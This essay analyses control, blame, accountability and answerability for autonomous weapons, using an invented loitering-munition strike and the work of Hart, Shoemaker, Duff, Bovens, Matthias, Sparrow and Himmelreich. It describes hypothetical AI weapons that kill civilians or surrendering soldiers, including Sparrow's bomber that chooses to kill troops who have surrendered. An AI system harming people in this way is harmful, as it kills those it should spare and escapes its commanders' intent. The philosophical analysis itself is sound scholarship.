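# Control, Responsibility, Accountability and Answerability in Debates about Autonomous Weapons

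## Four questions about one mistaken strike

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The American Phalanx gun, a simple example that detects and shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft, has been in service since the early 1980s. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning now let these weapons attack a wider set of targets in busier surroundings.

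When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, four questions arise. Control concerns who could have directed or stopped what happened. Responsibility concerns who deserves blame, accountability concerns whom an institution can punish, correct or force to pay, and answerability concerns who must explain. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, partly because their professions use the same words differently.

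### What the human chooses and what the machine chooses

The pilot of a remotely controlled drone watches a video feed, chooses a vehicle and fires at it. She may be wrong, but she has looked at that vehicle and judged it a target. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the philosophical debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), counts such drones among the weapons with a human "in the loop". The user of an autonomous weapon instead supplies a description of a target, and the weapon's software matches sensor data against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, concluded in a 2026 position paper that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

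Many of the disputed weapons are loitering munitions, flying bombs that circle over an area until they find something to hit. Oimann's example is the Israeli Harop, which searches a set area for targets that meet certain criteria. Azerbaijan reportedly used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a more recent case, the Russian V2U, which was deployed in February 2025 and can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved at any stage.

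Even here, people do much of the choosing. Military doctrine, as Sari describes it, treats target selection as a process that narrows a large pool of candidates step by step. With a loitering munition, people narrow the pool to a category of object in a certain place, and the machine then selects a particular vehicle on a particular road. The states negotiating on autonomous weapons still count such a weapon as autonomous. They meet in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group adopted the report of its last three years of sessions on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already provided that a weapon still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of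 the target. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that a system falls within the definition if people name a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to attack. The exception in the text is for cases such as a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified.

The United States draws a similar line, calling a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. That line can be unclear. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether a lone tank under a tree still belongs to the group the operator selected.

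### The example strike

Invented cases are common in this field. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), prepared for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, contains many set on land, at sea and in the air, and leaves the legal conclusions to its users. The following case is simpler than those.

Enemy armour is gathering somewhere in a stretch of farmland. A commander authorises 60 launches of a loitering munition, and an operator enters the settings and launches them. Each munition flies to an area of 4 square kilometres and searches it for armoured vehicles for up to 30 minutes. If it finds one, it dives and explodes. Otherwise it destroys itself. The operator cannot see through its camera or call it back. A private developer built the munition and trained its recognition software. The defence ministry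 tested it, found one wrong attack per 400 launches, and bought it anyway, which may have been reasonable. The state is the party to the war, and the commander and the ministry act on its behalf. During the operation, one munition's software classifies a civilian lorry as an armoured vehicle, and the munition destroys the lorry and kills three people.

An operator considering the next launch faces a 0.25 per cent risk of a wrong attack, which is a remote possibility. The commander who signs for all 60 launches accepts a risk of about 14 per cent, or roughly one in seven, that at least one attack will be wrong (1 − (399/400)⁶⁰). The expected number of wrong attacks is 60/400, or 0.15. These figures assume that the launches are independent of one another and that the farmland resembles the test range. The second assumption is doubtful. Software can mistake a lorry for a tank only if a lorry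 comes past, so the true error rate depends on the traffic.

The traffic can also change during the search. A square box of 4 square kilometres is 2 kilometres across, and a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour crosses it in two minutes. An operator could check the box at launch, find it empty of civilians, and no longer be right a quarter of an hour later. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Ireland's delegate made the general point that the operator's original assessment degrades more the longer a system operates and the farther it ranges. The delegate then described this as a concern about accountability, but that step from one of the four notions to another needs an argument.

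The commander did choose a relatively safe category. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that tanks, missiles and warships are much less likely to turn out to be civilian than objects that are military only because of their current use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Even if software recognised the bus perfectly, attacking it then would still be wrong. In the example strike, by contrast, the software misidentified a lorry that had not changed.

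### Four questions, five parties

**Control** is the capacity to direct an outcome or to prevent it. Any claim about control is incomplete until it names a time and an object. During the dive, nobody had any control over the munition. Before the launch, several parties had some:

- The commander could have authorised fewer launches, a different box or none at all.
- The operator could have held back a launch that looked wrong.
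- The developer could have made the software demand a closer match before attacking, at the price of letting more real tanks go.
- The ministry could have insisted on a video link and a recall signal.
- The state could have kept such munitions out of its arsenal.

No party could have steered the munition away from this particular lorry, but each could have prevented the deaths by acting differently earlier. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The lorry burned even though the example strike was limited in all four ways.

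**Responsibility** for the deaths means deserving blame for a wrong that led to them. The facts given so far do not show that anybody is to blame. The operator entered the settings correctly. The commander accepted a known risk, and whether that was wrong depends on what the enemy armour threatened, what other weapons were available and what she knew about the roads. If she knew that refugees were driving through the box, she is to blame. The developer's engineers would be to blame if they had hidden bad test results, and ministry officials if they had accepted the results without reading them. Philosophers disagree about whether a ministry or a state can itself deserve blame, in addition to the people in it. Oimann separates easy cases, in which somebody uses the weapon as a tool for a crime, from hard ones, in which the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly.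 As told, the example strike looks like a hard case, though one more fact could make it an easy one. Some philosophers think that hard cases leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems appropriate although nobody deserves it.

**Accountability** is liability to sanction, correction or payment imposed by an institution, such as a court, a military command or a parliament. A military court can try the operator or the commander, and a superior can relieve either of duty. The developer may face a lawsuit or lose its contract. Parliament can cut the ministry's budget or force a change in its testing rules. The state owes reparation for its own unlawful acts, even if no individual is guilty. Which of these measures are available depends on the law, which is unsettled on a point that matters for this strike. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify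 that the target is a military objective. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete this check before launch. Sari himself argues that the duty concerns the particular object attacked, and so continues until the weapon has found one. If he is right, nobody in the example could have finished the check before launch, however careful they were.

**Answerability** is the duty to give those entitled to ask an account of what was done and why. It is the easiest of the four to share, since each party knows something the others do not. The operator can say which settings she entered, and the commander can say why she wanted 60 launches there on that day. The developer can say what the training data contained and how many lorries were in it, and the ministry can explain why it found one error in 400 acceptable. The state can owe an account to its own parliament and to the country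 whose citizens died, and arguably to the families. The munition owes no account to anyone. According to the GGE on LAWS draft, the law of armed conflict likewise places its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and never on machines.

### Cases in which the notions come apart

Control, responsibility, accountability and answerability do not always occur together, as the five short invented cases in the table show. Each row concerns the person or body named first in it.

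| Case | Control | Blame | Accountability | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An air-defence officer shoots down a missile bound for a hospital, knowing that the wreckage will destroy an empty farmhouse. | Yes | No, the act is justified | No | Yes, to her superiors |
| A technician skips a sensor check. That night, while he sleeps, the munition hits a lorry because of the fault he would have found. | Not at impact, but earlier | Yes | Yes, a disciplinary charge | Yes |
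| A ministry must by law pay for all damage from its test flights. A flaw that no inspection could have revealed brings a munition down on a greenhouse. | Over whether to fly, not over the crash | No | Yes, payment | Not as a condition of the payment |
| A commander explains a reasonable launch decision to a safety board that can question her but cannot punish her. | Over the launch | No | No | Yes |
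| A commander launches into an area she knows to be full of refugees. An amnesty then rules out any penalty. | Over the launch | Yes | No | Yes, though no court can enforce it |

The technician's case is the easiest to read too much into. It shows that a person can be to blame for a harm even if they have no control at the moment it occurs. It does not refute the weaker claim that nobody is to blame for a harm they could never have prevented, because the technician had a chance that afternoon to prevent the harm. Much of the philosophical dispute about autonomous weapons is over how early and how indirect such a chance can be.

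The greenhouse case involves strict liability, a rule under which a party must pay even if nobody proves it was at fault. Legislators can have good reasons for such a rule, since it compensates the victim and gives the ministry an incentive to fly its tests somewhere else. But because the payment requires no finding of fault, a family that receives it learns nothing about whether anyone did wrong and may not even learn what happened.

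In the fourth case, an officer has a duty to explain the strike because she held authority and because of what happened when she used it. People tend to treat this duty as a sign of guilt. When a board summons her, onlookers suspect her of something, and her lawyers may advise her to say little. A good explanation fulfils the duty but doesn't show that she never had it.

The amnesty case reverses the greenhouse case, with blame but no penalty. Oimann accepts that a person can be morally responsible without being accountable, and accountable without being morally responsible. She adds that accountability often presupposes moral responsibility, especially in criminal law. These claims are compatible, because one counterexample refutes the claim that two things always go together, but not the claim that they often do, or that they do in a criminal court.

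### One word in two senses

An equivocation is an error in which a word changes its sense between the steps of an argument. Here is one about the strike:

> Nobody was responsible for the munition's turn towards the lorry.
> So nobody is responsible for the three deaths.

The first line is true if "responsible" means "in control", since no human directed the turn. The second line is meant as a claim about blame. With those meanings written out, the argument is that nobody controlled the turn towards the lorry, so nobody deserves blame for the deaths. This conclusion needs a further premise. The obvious candidate is that people deserve blame only for harms whose last step they controlled, but the sleeping technician is a counterexample. A weaker premise, that people deserve blame only for harms they could at some point have prevented, is much more plausible, but it doesn't support the conclusion,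 because the commander could have prevented the deaths by not launching.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can make the same mistake from the other side. They may argue that responsibility has not gone missing because the state is responsible for the strike, meaning that it must pay compensation. This does not answer a critic who was asking whether anybody deserves blame.

An argument that equivocates can still have a true conclusion. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the three deaths, and perhaps weak control over a weapon indirectly makes it harder for courts to punish anyone or for officers to explain a strike. But these claims need premises of their own. The remaining question is which inferences from one notion to another hold when each word keeps a single meaning.

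## Why philosophers, lawyers and officials use the same words differently

Few writers on autonomous weapons use each of these words with a single meaning, and those who do often choose different meanings. Part of the reason is historical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "responsibility" entered the European languages only in the late eighteenth century, in debates about representative government. A responsible government was one that had to answer to the people, and John Stuart Mill still used the word that way in the mid-nineteenth century. Philosophers later associated it with free will and blame, and lawyers with liability. Officials kept something close to the original meaning, though they now tend to call it accountability.

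In the 1960s H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg independently listed the senses of "responsible". Feinberg identified ten or eleven, and Hart identified four. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits both with showing that writers on law and morals often used the word in different senses without realising it, sometimes within their own work. He adds that many philosophers still switch between senses whenever it suits their argument.

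### Hart's sea captain

Hart, a legal philosopher, introduced his list in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship. Karin Boxer examines the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position or task. Hart uses "role" loosely. If two friends on a mountain agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. The captain was also responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that his drinking caused it. This is causal responsibility, which does not require a mind. The captain himself maintained that the winter storms were responsible.

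The doctors considered the captain responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Hart calls this capacity-responsibility. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces Hart's view to the abilities to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. One court found the captain criminally responsible for his negligence, another held him legally responsible for the losses, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. These are all cases of liability-responsibility, the first two legal and the third moral.

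Suppose a ministry spokesman says after the example strike that the commander was responsible for it. He is right in the role sense, since authorising the launches was her job, and in the causal sense, since the munition would not have flown without her authorisation. She is presumably also sane, and so responsible in the capacity sense. But many listeners will take him to mean that she deserves blame or punishment, which none of these senses settles. The munition was responsible for the deaths in the causal sense, just as the storms were responsible for the shipwreck. Hart noticed that when speaking of a living person, "was responsible" usually expresses causation and "is responsible" expresses liability.

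The captain also behaved irresponsibly. Hart explained this use of the word through role-responsibility, because a responsible person takes her duties seriously. Boxer thinks it is a separate sense, partly because a person must already have responsibilities before she can be irresponsible about them. A ministry that promises "responsible" use of autonomous weapons is using the word as praise, and the promise does not specify who will take the blame or pay when a strike goes wrong.

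### What philosophers mean by accountability

In moral philosophy, "accountability" usually involves no institution, which can surprise readers from law or government. According to Shoemaker's *Responsibility* (2020), philosophers once studied free will mostly to find out what could justify punishment, including punishment by God. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), Peter Strawson started from ordinary emotions instead. If someone steps on your foot, you resent it, but you stop if you learn that somebody else pushed him. Strawson thought we had to understand responsibility through such reactions and people's reasons for dropping them.

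Some philosophers held that people are responsible for whatever expresses their deepest selves. Susan Wolf objected that criticising someone on those grounds was like criticising a car's bent axle for the noise it makes. Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) replied that such criticism goes deeper, because it concerns what a person stands for. Watson called this face of responsibility attributability. For example, a man who stays away from a dangerous rescue may show himself to be a coward even if nobody had a right to demand that he go.

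Accountability, Watson's other face of responsibility, concerns what people owe one another. Someone is accountable in this sense when she has violated a legitimate demand and had some way to avoid doing so. Many philosophers add that blaming her is fair only if she had some control over what she did. Brink and Nelkin (2024) also use "accountability" for the kind of responsibility that blame presupposes. A person can be accountable in this sense even where there is no court, contract or superior officer.

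Shoemaker divided responsibility into three kinds in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and developed the scheme in a 2015 book. As Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of that book, explains, each kind goes with a pair of emotions:

- Attributability concerns a person's character, and makes admiration or disdain fitting.
- Answerability concerns her judgement, and makes pride or regret fitting. She must be able to weigh reasons well enough to say why she did one thing and not another.
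- Accountability concerns her regard for others, and makes gratitude or anger fitting. It requires a capacity for empathy.

Suppose an official approved the munition in the example strike without considering the people who might drive through a target area. The families' anger at him would be fitting, which would make him accountable in Shoemaker's sense even if no court, board or employer could punish him.

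In 2011 Shoemaker wrote that to hold someone to account is "precisely to sanction that person". But he counted an expression of resentment as a sanction, so an angry letter from the families would be enough. By 2020 he had separated blame more sharply from punishment. He argued that anger seeks an acknowledgement from the offender, and that the hurt this causes is a side effect. Talbert doubts that anger always seeks acknowledgement, since people stay angry at the dead and at committed torturers, from whom they don't expect any.

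### One kind of responsibility or three

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to the 2011 paper with the same main title, Angela Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it, and such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect one's evaluation of reasons. It makes no sense to ask a woman to justify her height, but she can be asked to justify her contempt for a colleague, even if she never chose to feel it, and many of the things she forgets to do.

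Smith argues against treating attributability as a separate kind of responsibility by pointing to obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains much of what a sufferer feels and does. If people were responsible for any trait that explained their conduct, sufferers would be responsible for their disorder, and hardly anyone thinks they are.

Smith argues that accountability is not a separate kind of responsibility, using a married couple from Shoemaker's paper. In one story, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted at other gifts and carnations are her least favorite flower. She eventually gives up in silent disappointment. In the other, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker treats George as answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith changes the first story so that Martha finally loses patience and complains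 with obvious resentment. George has done exactly what he did before, so it would be odd if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility. Smith concludes that the affairs differ from the carnations only in how serious the failing is.

This argument works well against any definition that depends on how the blamer reacts, but less well against Shoemaker's 2015 book, which distinguishes kinds of responsibility by what the offender is able to do. Shoemaker suggests that some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum may be answerable without being accountable, because they can compare reasons but have difficulty with empathy. He suggests that the reverse may be true of some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, who judge poorly but can still feel what they have done to another person. If he has described these people correctly, no single ability underlies every form of blame.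 Smith could reply that feeling what one has done to someone already involves seeing a reason against it. The dispute would then be about how much judgement an emotion contains, and she admits that she knows no way to settle that question by examples.

The disagreement between Smith and Shoemaker hardly matters for the example strike. The operator, the commander and the officials presumably have all the abilities in question, so Smith and Shoemaker could agree about whom it makes sense to blame. The more important point is that Smith uses "answerability" to mean being open to a demand in principle, so a person can be answerable even when nobody is entitled to make the demand. She also treats legal punishment as a separate matter with its own conditions. A philosopher who says that all moral responsibility is answerability is therefore not proposing that hearings replace trials.

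Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility comes before people's reactions or depends on them. Some hold that a person is responsible because she had certain abilities, such as control, and that resentment at best tracks this fact. Others, following Strawson, hold that appropriate reactions settle who is responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon sorted writers on the responsibility gap by these two views and found that everyone who believed in the gap held the first. Their method may partly explain this result, because they took words like "control" and "autonomy" as signs of the first view, and people usually describe the gap in those words. Still, two philosophers could agree on every fact about the strike and disagree about whether it leaves a gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, two philosophers of technology, distinguish four kinds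 of gap.

### Answering for an act and being liable for it

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, uses "answerability" for the first of two stages, the second being liability. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), he imagines a driver who has damaged a parked car. The driver is answerable to the owner, who should not blame him straight away but can expect an explanation, and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. If he swerved to avoid a child, he has justified what he did, and no blame follows. If he swerved to avoid a snail, or if his steering failed because he never had it checked, she may blame him, and he is then liable. In all these cases he accepts that he damaged the car. He could deny even answerability if an unforeseeable fit had knocked him unconscious, because then he would have done nothing.

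Duff argues that criminal trials have the same two stages but usually place the line between them later. The prosecution must first prove the prohibited act and the mens rea, the mental element such as intent or recklessness. Until it does, the defendant has nothing to answer for in court. Even then, he can avoid conviction with a defence, for instance that he wounded an attacker to save his own life.

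Some British statutes require defendants to answer for their conduct sooner. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, the prosecution need only prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food. She can then escape conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. Duff calls this strict answerability. Under strict liability, she would be convicted despite her precautions. Duff observes that answerability in ordinary life is usually strict. Someone who knocks over your vase owes you an explanation even if a running child pushed him into it.

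By this standard the families of the dead can expect an explanation from the ministry before anyone has shown that it was at fault. But Duff's answerability involves more than a duty to explain, because whoever must answer is presumed to be to blame until they give a good answer. An officer who reports to a safety board after every launch as a routine part of her job faces no such presumption.

Duff also asks to whom a person must answer. Watson had called responsibility a three-term relation, in which someone is responsible to others for something, and *Holding others responsible* builds on this remark. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Duff ties responsibility to those who have the standing to call a person to account. In *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, he adds that those who do so must themselves attend seriously to the answer and be ready to answer in turn. On this view, a ministry that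 questions the operator about her settings should be ready to tell her why it bought a munition without a recall signal.

Gardner calls the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse "basic responsibility". In his example, A hits B, who falls and knocks C over. B can describe the blow, but he has no more reason to give for knocking C over than a fridge would if it had been pushed into C. The munition, like the fridge, never has reasons to give. An engineer may be able to explain why it dived, but not by citing the munition's reasons. Being able to explain oneself is also different from having a duty to do so. Most adults could justify their choice of career to a stranger on a train, but they have no duty to.

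### Accountability to a forum

Scholars of public administration use "accountability" for a relationship between people who hold power and those who check on them. In Mark Bovens's influential definition, from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Answerability is therefore one part of Bovens's accountability, whereas in Shoemaker's scheme neither is part of the other.

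The possibility of consequences matters to Bovens because without it the actor would merely be supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or pressure on a minister to resign, which makes some cases hard to classify. One is the commander who explains her launch to a safety board with no power to punish. Bovens could reasonably call her accountable if the board publishes a report that can end her career, but she has only explained herself if it reports in private and nobody acts on the report.

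Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi apply this approach to AI in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They define accountability in terms of answerability and give three conditions for it: recognition of an authority, the possibility of interrogation, and a limit on power. They also list seven features of an accountability relationship, namely its context, range, agent, forum, standards, process and implications.

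In the example strike, the context might be the purchase of weapons in wartime. The agent is the ministry, which explains its testing of the munition to the forum, a parliamentary committee. The range is limited to the tests. The committee compares the rate of one wrong attack in 400 with a standard set in advance. The process is a public hearing, and the implication of a bad result is a block on further purchases. A general call for accountability leaves much of this open. This arrangement would not hold the operator or the commander accountable, and it would pay the families nothing.

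Novelli and his co-authors also distinguish four goals that accountability can serve: compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. A ministry could publish excellent reports on its munitions but face no enforcement. Whether it counts as accountable depends on which goal the speaker has in mind.

### "The operator is accountable for the strike"

Suppose an army board can summon the operator of an autonomous weapon after a strike, question her about the settings she entered and relieve her of duty. She entered them correctly and had no reason to doubt her instructions. Is she accountable for the strike?

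She is accountable in Bovens's sense, because the board is a forum to which she owes an explanation of her part in the strike, and she may face consequences. This is true even if the board clears her, because she still had to submit to its judgement. She is not accountable in Watson's or Shoemaker's sense. She violated no legitimate demand and showed no disregard for the people in the lorry, so resentment towards her would not be fitting. Duff could say that she was answerable for the launch but not liable, because she had a good answer.

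An army spokesman might tell a journalist that the operator is accountable, meaning that she must answer to the board. The families may then conclude that the army has found her at fault. A philosopher at a conference might say that nobody is accountable for the strike, meaning that nobody is to blame, and an official might object that an inquiry is already under way. Both could be right. Negotiators who put "responsibility" and "accountability" into the same treaty draft can misunderstand one another in the same way.

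The table matches each author's terms with control, responsibility (in the sense of blame), accountability to an institution and answerability.

| Author | Term | Nearest notion | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Role-responsibility | None | It consists of duties attached to a position, which may include a duty to explain. |
| Hart | Causal responsibility | None | Storms and munitions can have it. |
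| Hart | Capacity-responsibility | None | It is a general ability of a person, while control concerns a particular outcome at a particular time. |
| Hart | Legal liability-responsibility | Accountability | It leaves out parliaments and military superiors. |
| Hart | Moral liability-responsibility | Responsibility | It can include a moral duty to make amends. |
| Gardner | Basic responsibility | Answerability | It is an ability to explain oneself, without any duty to do so. |
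| Watson | Attributability | None | It concerns character, even where nobody has violated a demand. |
| Watson, Brink and Nelkin | Accountability | Responsibility | The match is close. |
| Shoemaker | Attributability | None | It concerns character. |
| Shoemaker | Answerability | Answerability | It rests on an ability to weigh reasons, without any duty to report them. |
| Shoemaker | Accountability | Responsibility | It also covers slights that are not wrongs. |
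| Smith | Answerability | Answerability | It can exist when nobody is entitled to ask, and it is the basis of all moral blame. |
| Duff | Answerability | Answerability | It adds a presumption of blame. |
| Duff | Liability | Responsibility in moral life, accountability in court | One word covers both blame and conviction. |
| Bovens | Accountability | Answerability and accountability together | It requires both an explanation and possible consequences, which may be informal. |
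| Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi | Accountability | Answerability and accountability together | Enforcement is only one of its four goals. |

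## Does missing control mean that nobody is to blame?

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses the case of a vehicle on Mars to show that people with less control over a machine bear less responsibility for it, or none. A technician on Earth steers the vehicle by radio. A sandstorm hides the ground, each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle has software that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and uses them to steer. It falls into a hole again. This time no command from the technician led it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered on Mars.

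Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases like the second one. He argues that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she has control over her behaviour and its consequences. With ordinary products, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

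Three years later Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. In his example, the machine fully understands the situation and has its reasons, perhaps that prisoners would be too much of a burden to guard. Sparrow asked whom we should put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers about such behaviour, and in any case they could not predict or control the choices of a system that learns. The commander did not control those choices either. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that moved us. Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to send such weapons to war.

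### The argument step by step

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over it.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no human controls the selection.
3. So no human deserves blame for the deaths that follow.
4. The weapon cannot deserve blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame for those deaths.
6. An army may use a weapon only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes.
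7. So armies may not use autonomous weapons.

Matthias argued for steps 1 to 3 for learning machines in general. He never drew a conclusion like step 7, because he thought society could no longer do without such machines and would have to change its morals and laws instead. Sparrow added the remaining steps. The philosopher Michael Robillard left control out when he summarised the argument in order to attack it in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. His version simply states as a premise that nobody could justly hold the programmers or the military users responsible. But that premise needs support, and Matthias and Sparrow both supported it by pointing to missing control.

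The argument fails in the move from step 2 to step 3, because step 1 is about control over a harm, while step 2 is about control over a weapon's selection of a target. Sparrow shifts between the two. He worries that soldiers will be "responsible for the actions of machines whose decisions they did not control", and soon afterwards writes that if the machines really choose their own targets, we cannot hold the commander "responsible for the deaths that ensue". But someone can lack control over a machine's decision and still have had some control over whether anyone died. The argument would work if step 1 required control over the selection itself, but the case of the sleeping technician has already ruled out that reading.

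The meaning of "responsible" also shifts. According to Matthias, calling a person responsible means either that she "should be able to offer an explanation of her intentions and beliefs", or that resentment, praise and similar reactions to her are appropriate. In the first sense, there is no responsibility gap in the example strike, because the commander can explain what she intended and believed. Matthias says in a footnote that he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together. Sparrow does much the same when he says he means "moral and legal responsibility and not mere causal responsibility". This rules out confusion with causal responsibility, but moral and legal responsibility can still be confused with each other.

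People still infer from a lack of control that nobody is to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses AI agents rather than weapons, states that responsibility gaps occur because of a lack of control. It argues that it is hard to blame any one individual because users, developers and others lack "complete control" of an agent. But nobody has complete control over a car or a dog either, and we still blame drivers and dog owners. It may also be hard to blame one individual because several are to blame.

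Sparrow's claim was narrower than many later versions of it. He wrote that if a weapon is autonomous only in that its behaviour is sometimes unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery. Some shells will land in the wrong place, and "responsibility for the decision to fire remains with the commanding officer". His argument concerns machines whose orders influence their actions without determining them, and he admitted that the sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. The weapons he surveyed included LOCAAS, a planned American munition that would search 33 square miles for missile launchers, armour and similar targets. The munition in the example strike is much closer to LOCAAS than to the vengeful bomber, and its misreading of a lorry looks more like a stray shell than a choice, so by Sparrow's standards the strike may leave no responsibility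 gap.

### Control over an attack and control over a risk

The commander in the example strike could decide how much risk of wrong attacks to accept, but not whether a munition would hit this particular lorry. The table extends the earlier calculation to an operation ten times as large.

| Launches | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 60 | 0.15 | about 14% |
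| 600 | 1.5 | about 78% |

After 277 launches, at least one wrong attack is more likely than not, assuming the launches are independent. If the errors have a common cause, such as a type of farm lorry that the software nearly always misreads, they will tend to cluster. The expected number of wrong attacks stays the same if the overall error rate does, but more operations will have none and more will have several.

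The commander chooses a row of this table when she approves 60 launches instead of 600, but she cannot control which vehicle, if any, the software will misread.

Matthias recognised that one can predict the behaviour of learning machines statistically, but he dismissed the point in a footnote. Even if 97 per cent of lifts work within 1 per cent of their best performance, he wrote, that is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. He is right that it is no guarantee, but blame does not require one. We blame a drunk driver for driving even though he cannot know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone.

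Matthias came close to this reply in another example, a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure. Matthias conceded that it might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He called this "a different point", though it may well be central to deciding who deserves blame.

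### What a known risk shows about blame

If the commander knew the test results, she cannot excuse a wrong attack as unforeseeable, even though she could not have known where or when it would happen or who the victims would be. If the ministry withheld the results from her, she still has that excuse, and the case for blaming the ministry is stronger.

However, a person can knowingly take a risk without doing wrong. Shervin Mirzaeighazi and Jakob Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, give the example of someone who goes on holiday, with due care, although she knows that robbers might attack her or her plane might crash. If either happens, she is not responsible for it. The example is a little too easy, because she mainly endangers herself and the robbers can be blamed for the attack. But the same point applies to ambulances. A city that lets its ambulances drive fast can be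 nearly certain that over enough years one of them will kill a pedestrian. If the drivers are well trained and the speed saves many patients, there may be nobody to blame when that happens.

The figure of 78 per cent proves less than it seems to, because almost any dangerous activity will eventually kill someone if it is repeated often enough. Whether the commander did wrong depends on the military need and the alternatives, including any easy precaution she did not take.

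The number of launches does matter for precautions. If each wrong attack kills three people, as in the example strike, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.45 for 60 launches and 4.5 for 600. A commander who signs for 600 and later says that she never expected a mistake has not done this calculation. A day spent watching the farm roads from the air takes about the same effort in either case, but it can prevent ten times as many deaths in the larger operation. Skipping it can therefore be reasonable for 60 launches and careless for 600.

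### Himmelreich's commander

Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, worked out in detail what kind of control a commander has. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that responsibility gaps would be a moral problem. In his case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender because it has wrongly identified them as legitimate. According to Himmelreich, it is enough for control over an outcome that:

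- there is an order the person can give;
- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander does not meet this standard of control over the outcome "this lorry burns", because the second condition fails. If she had ordered the same launch on a slightly different afternoon, the lorry might have been a kilometre further on, or the light might have been better, and the software might have let it pass.

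A broader outcome is that a munition searches the box, with a small chance of attacking something that is not a tank. This happens whenever the commander orders the launch and never when she doesn't. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, as opposed to a particular one, and argues that the commander controls it. She therefore controls a risk of harm, even though she doesn't control whether a particular harm occurs.

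The third condition prevents people from being said to control an outcome just because it is described vaguely enough. For example, "Either the lorry burns or it doesn't" is true whether or not the commander launches, so she does not control that outcome.

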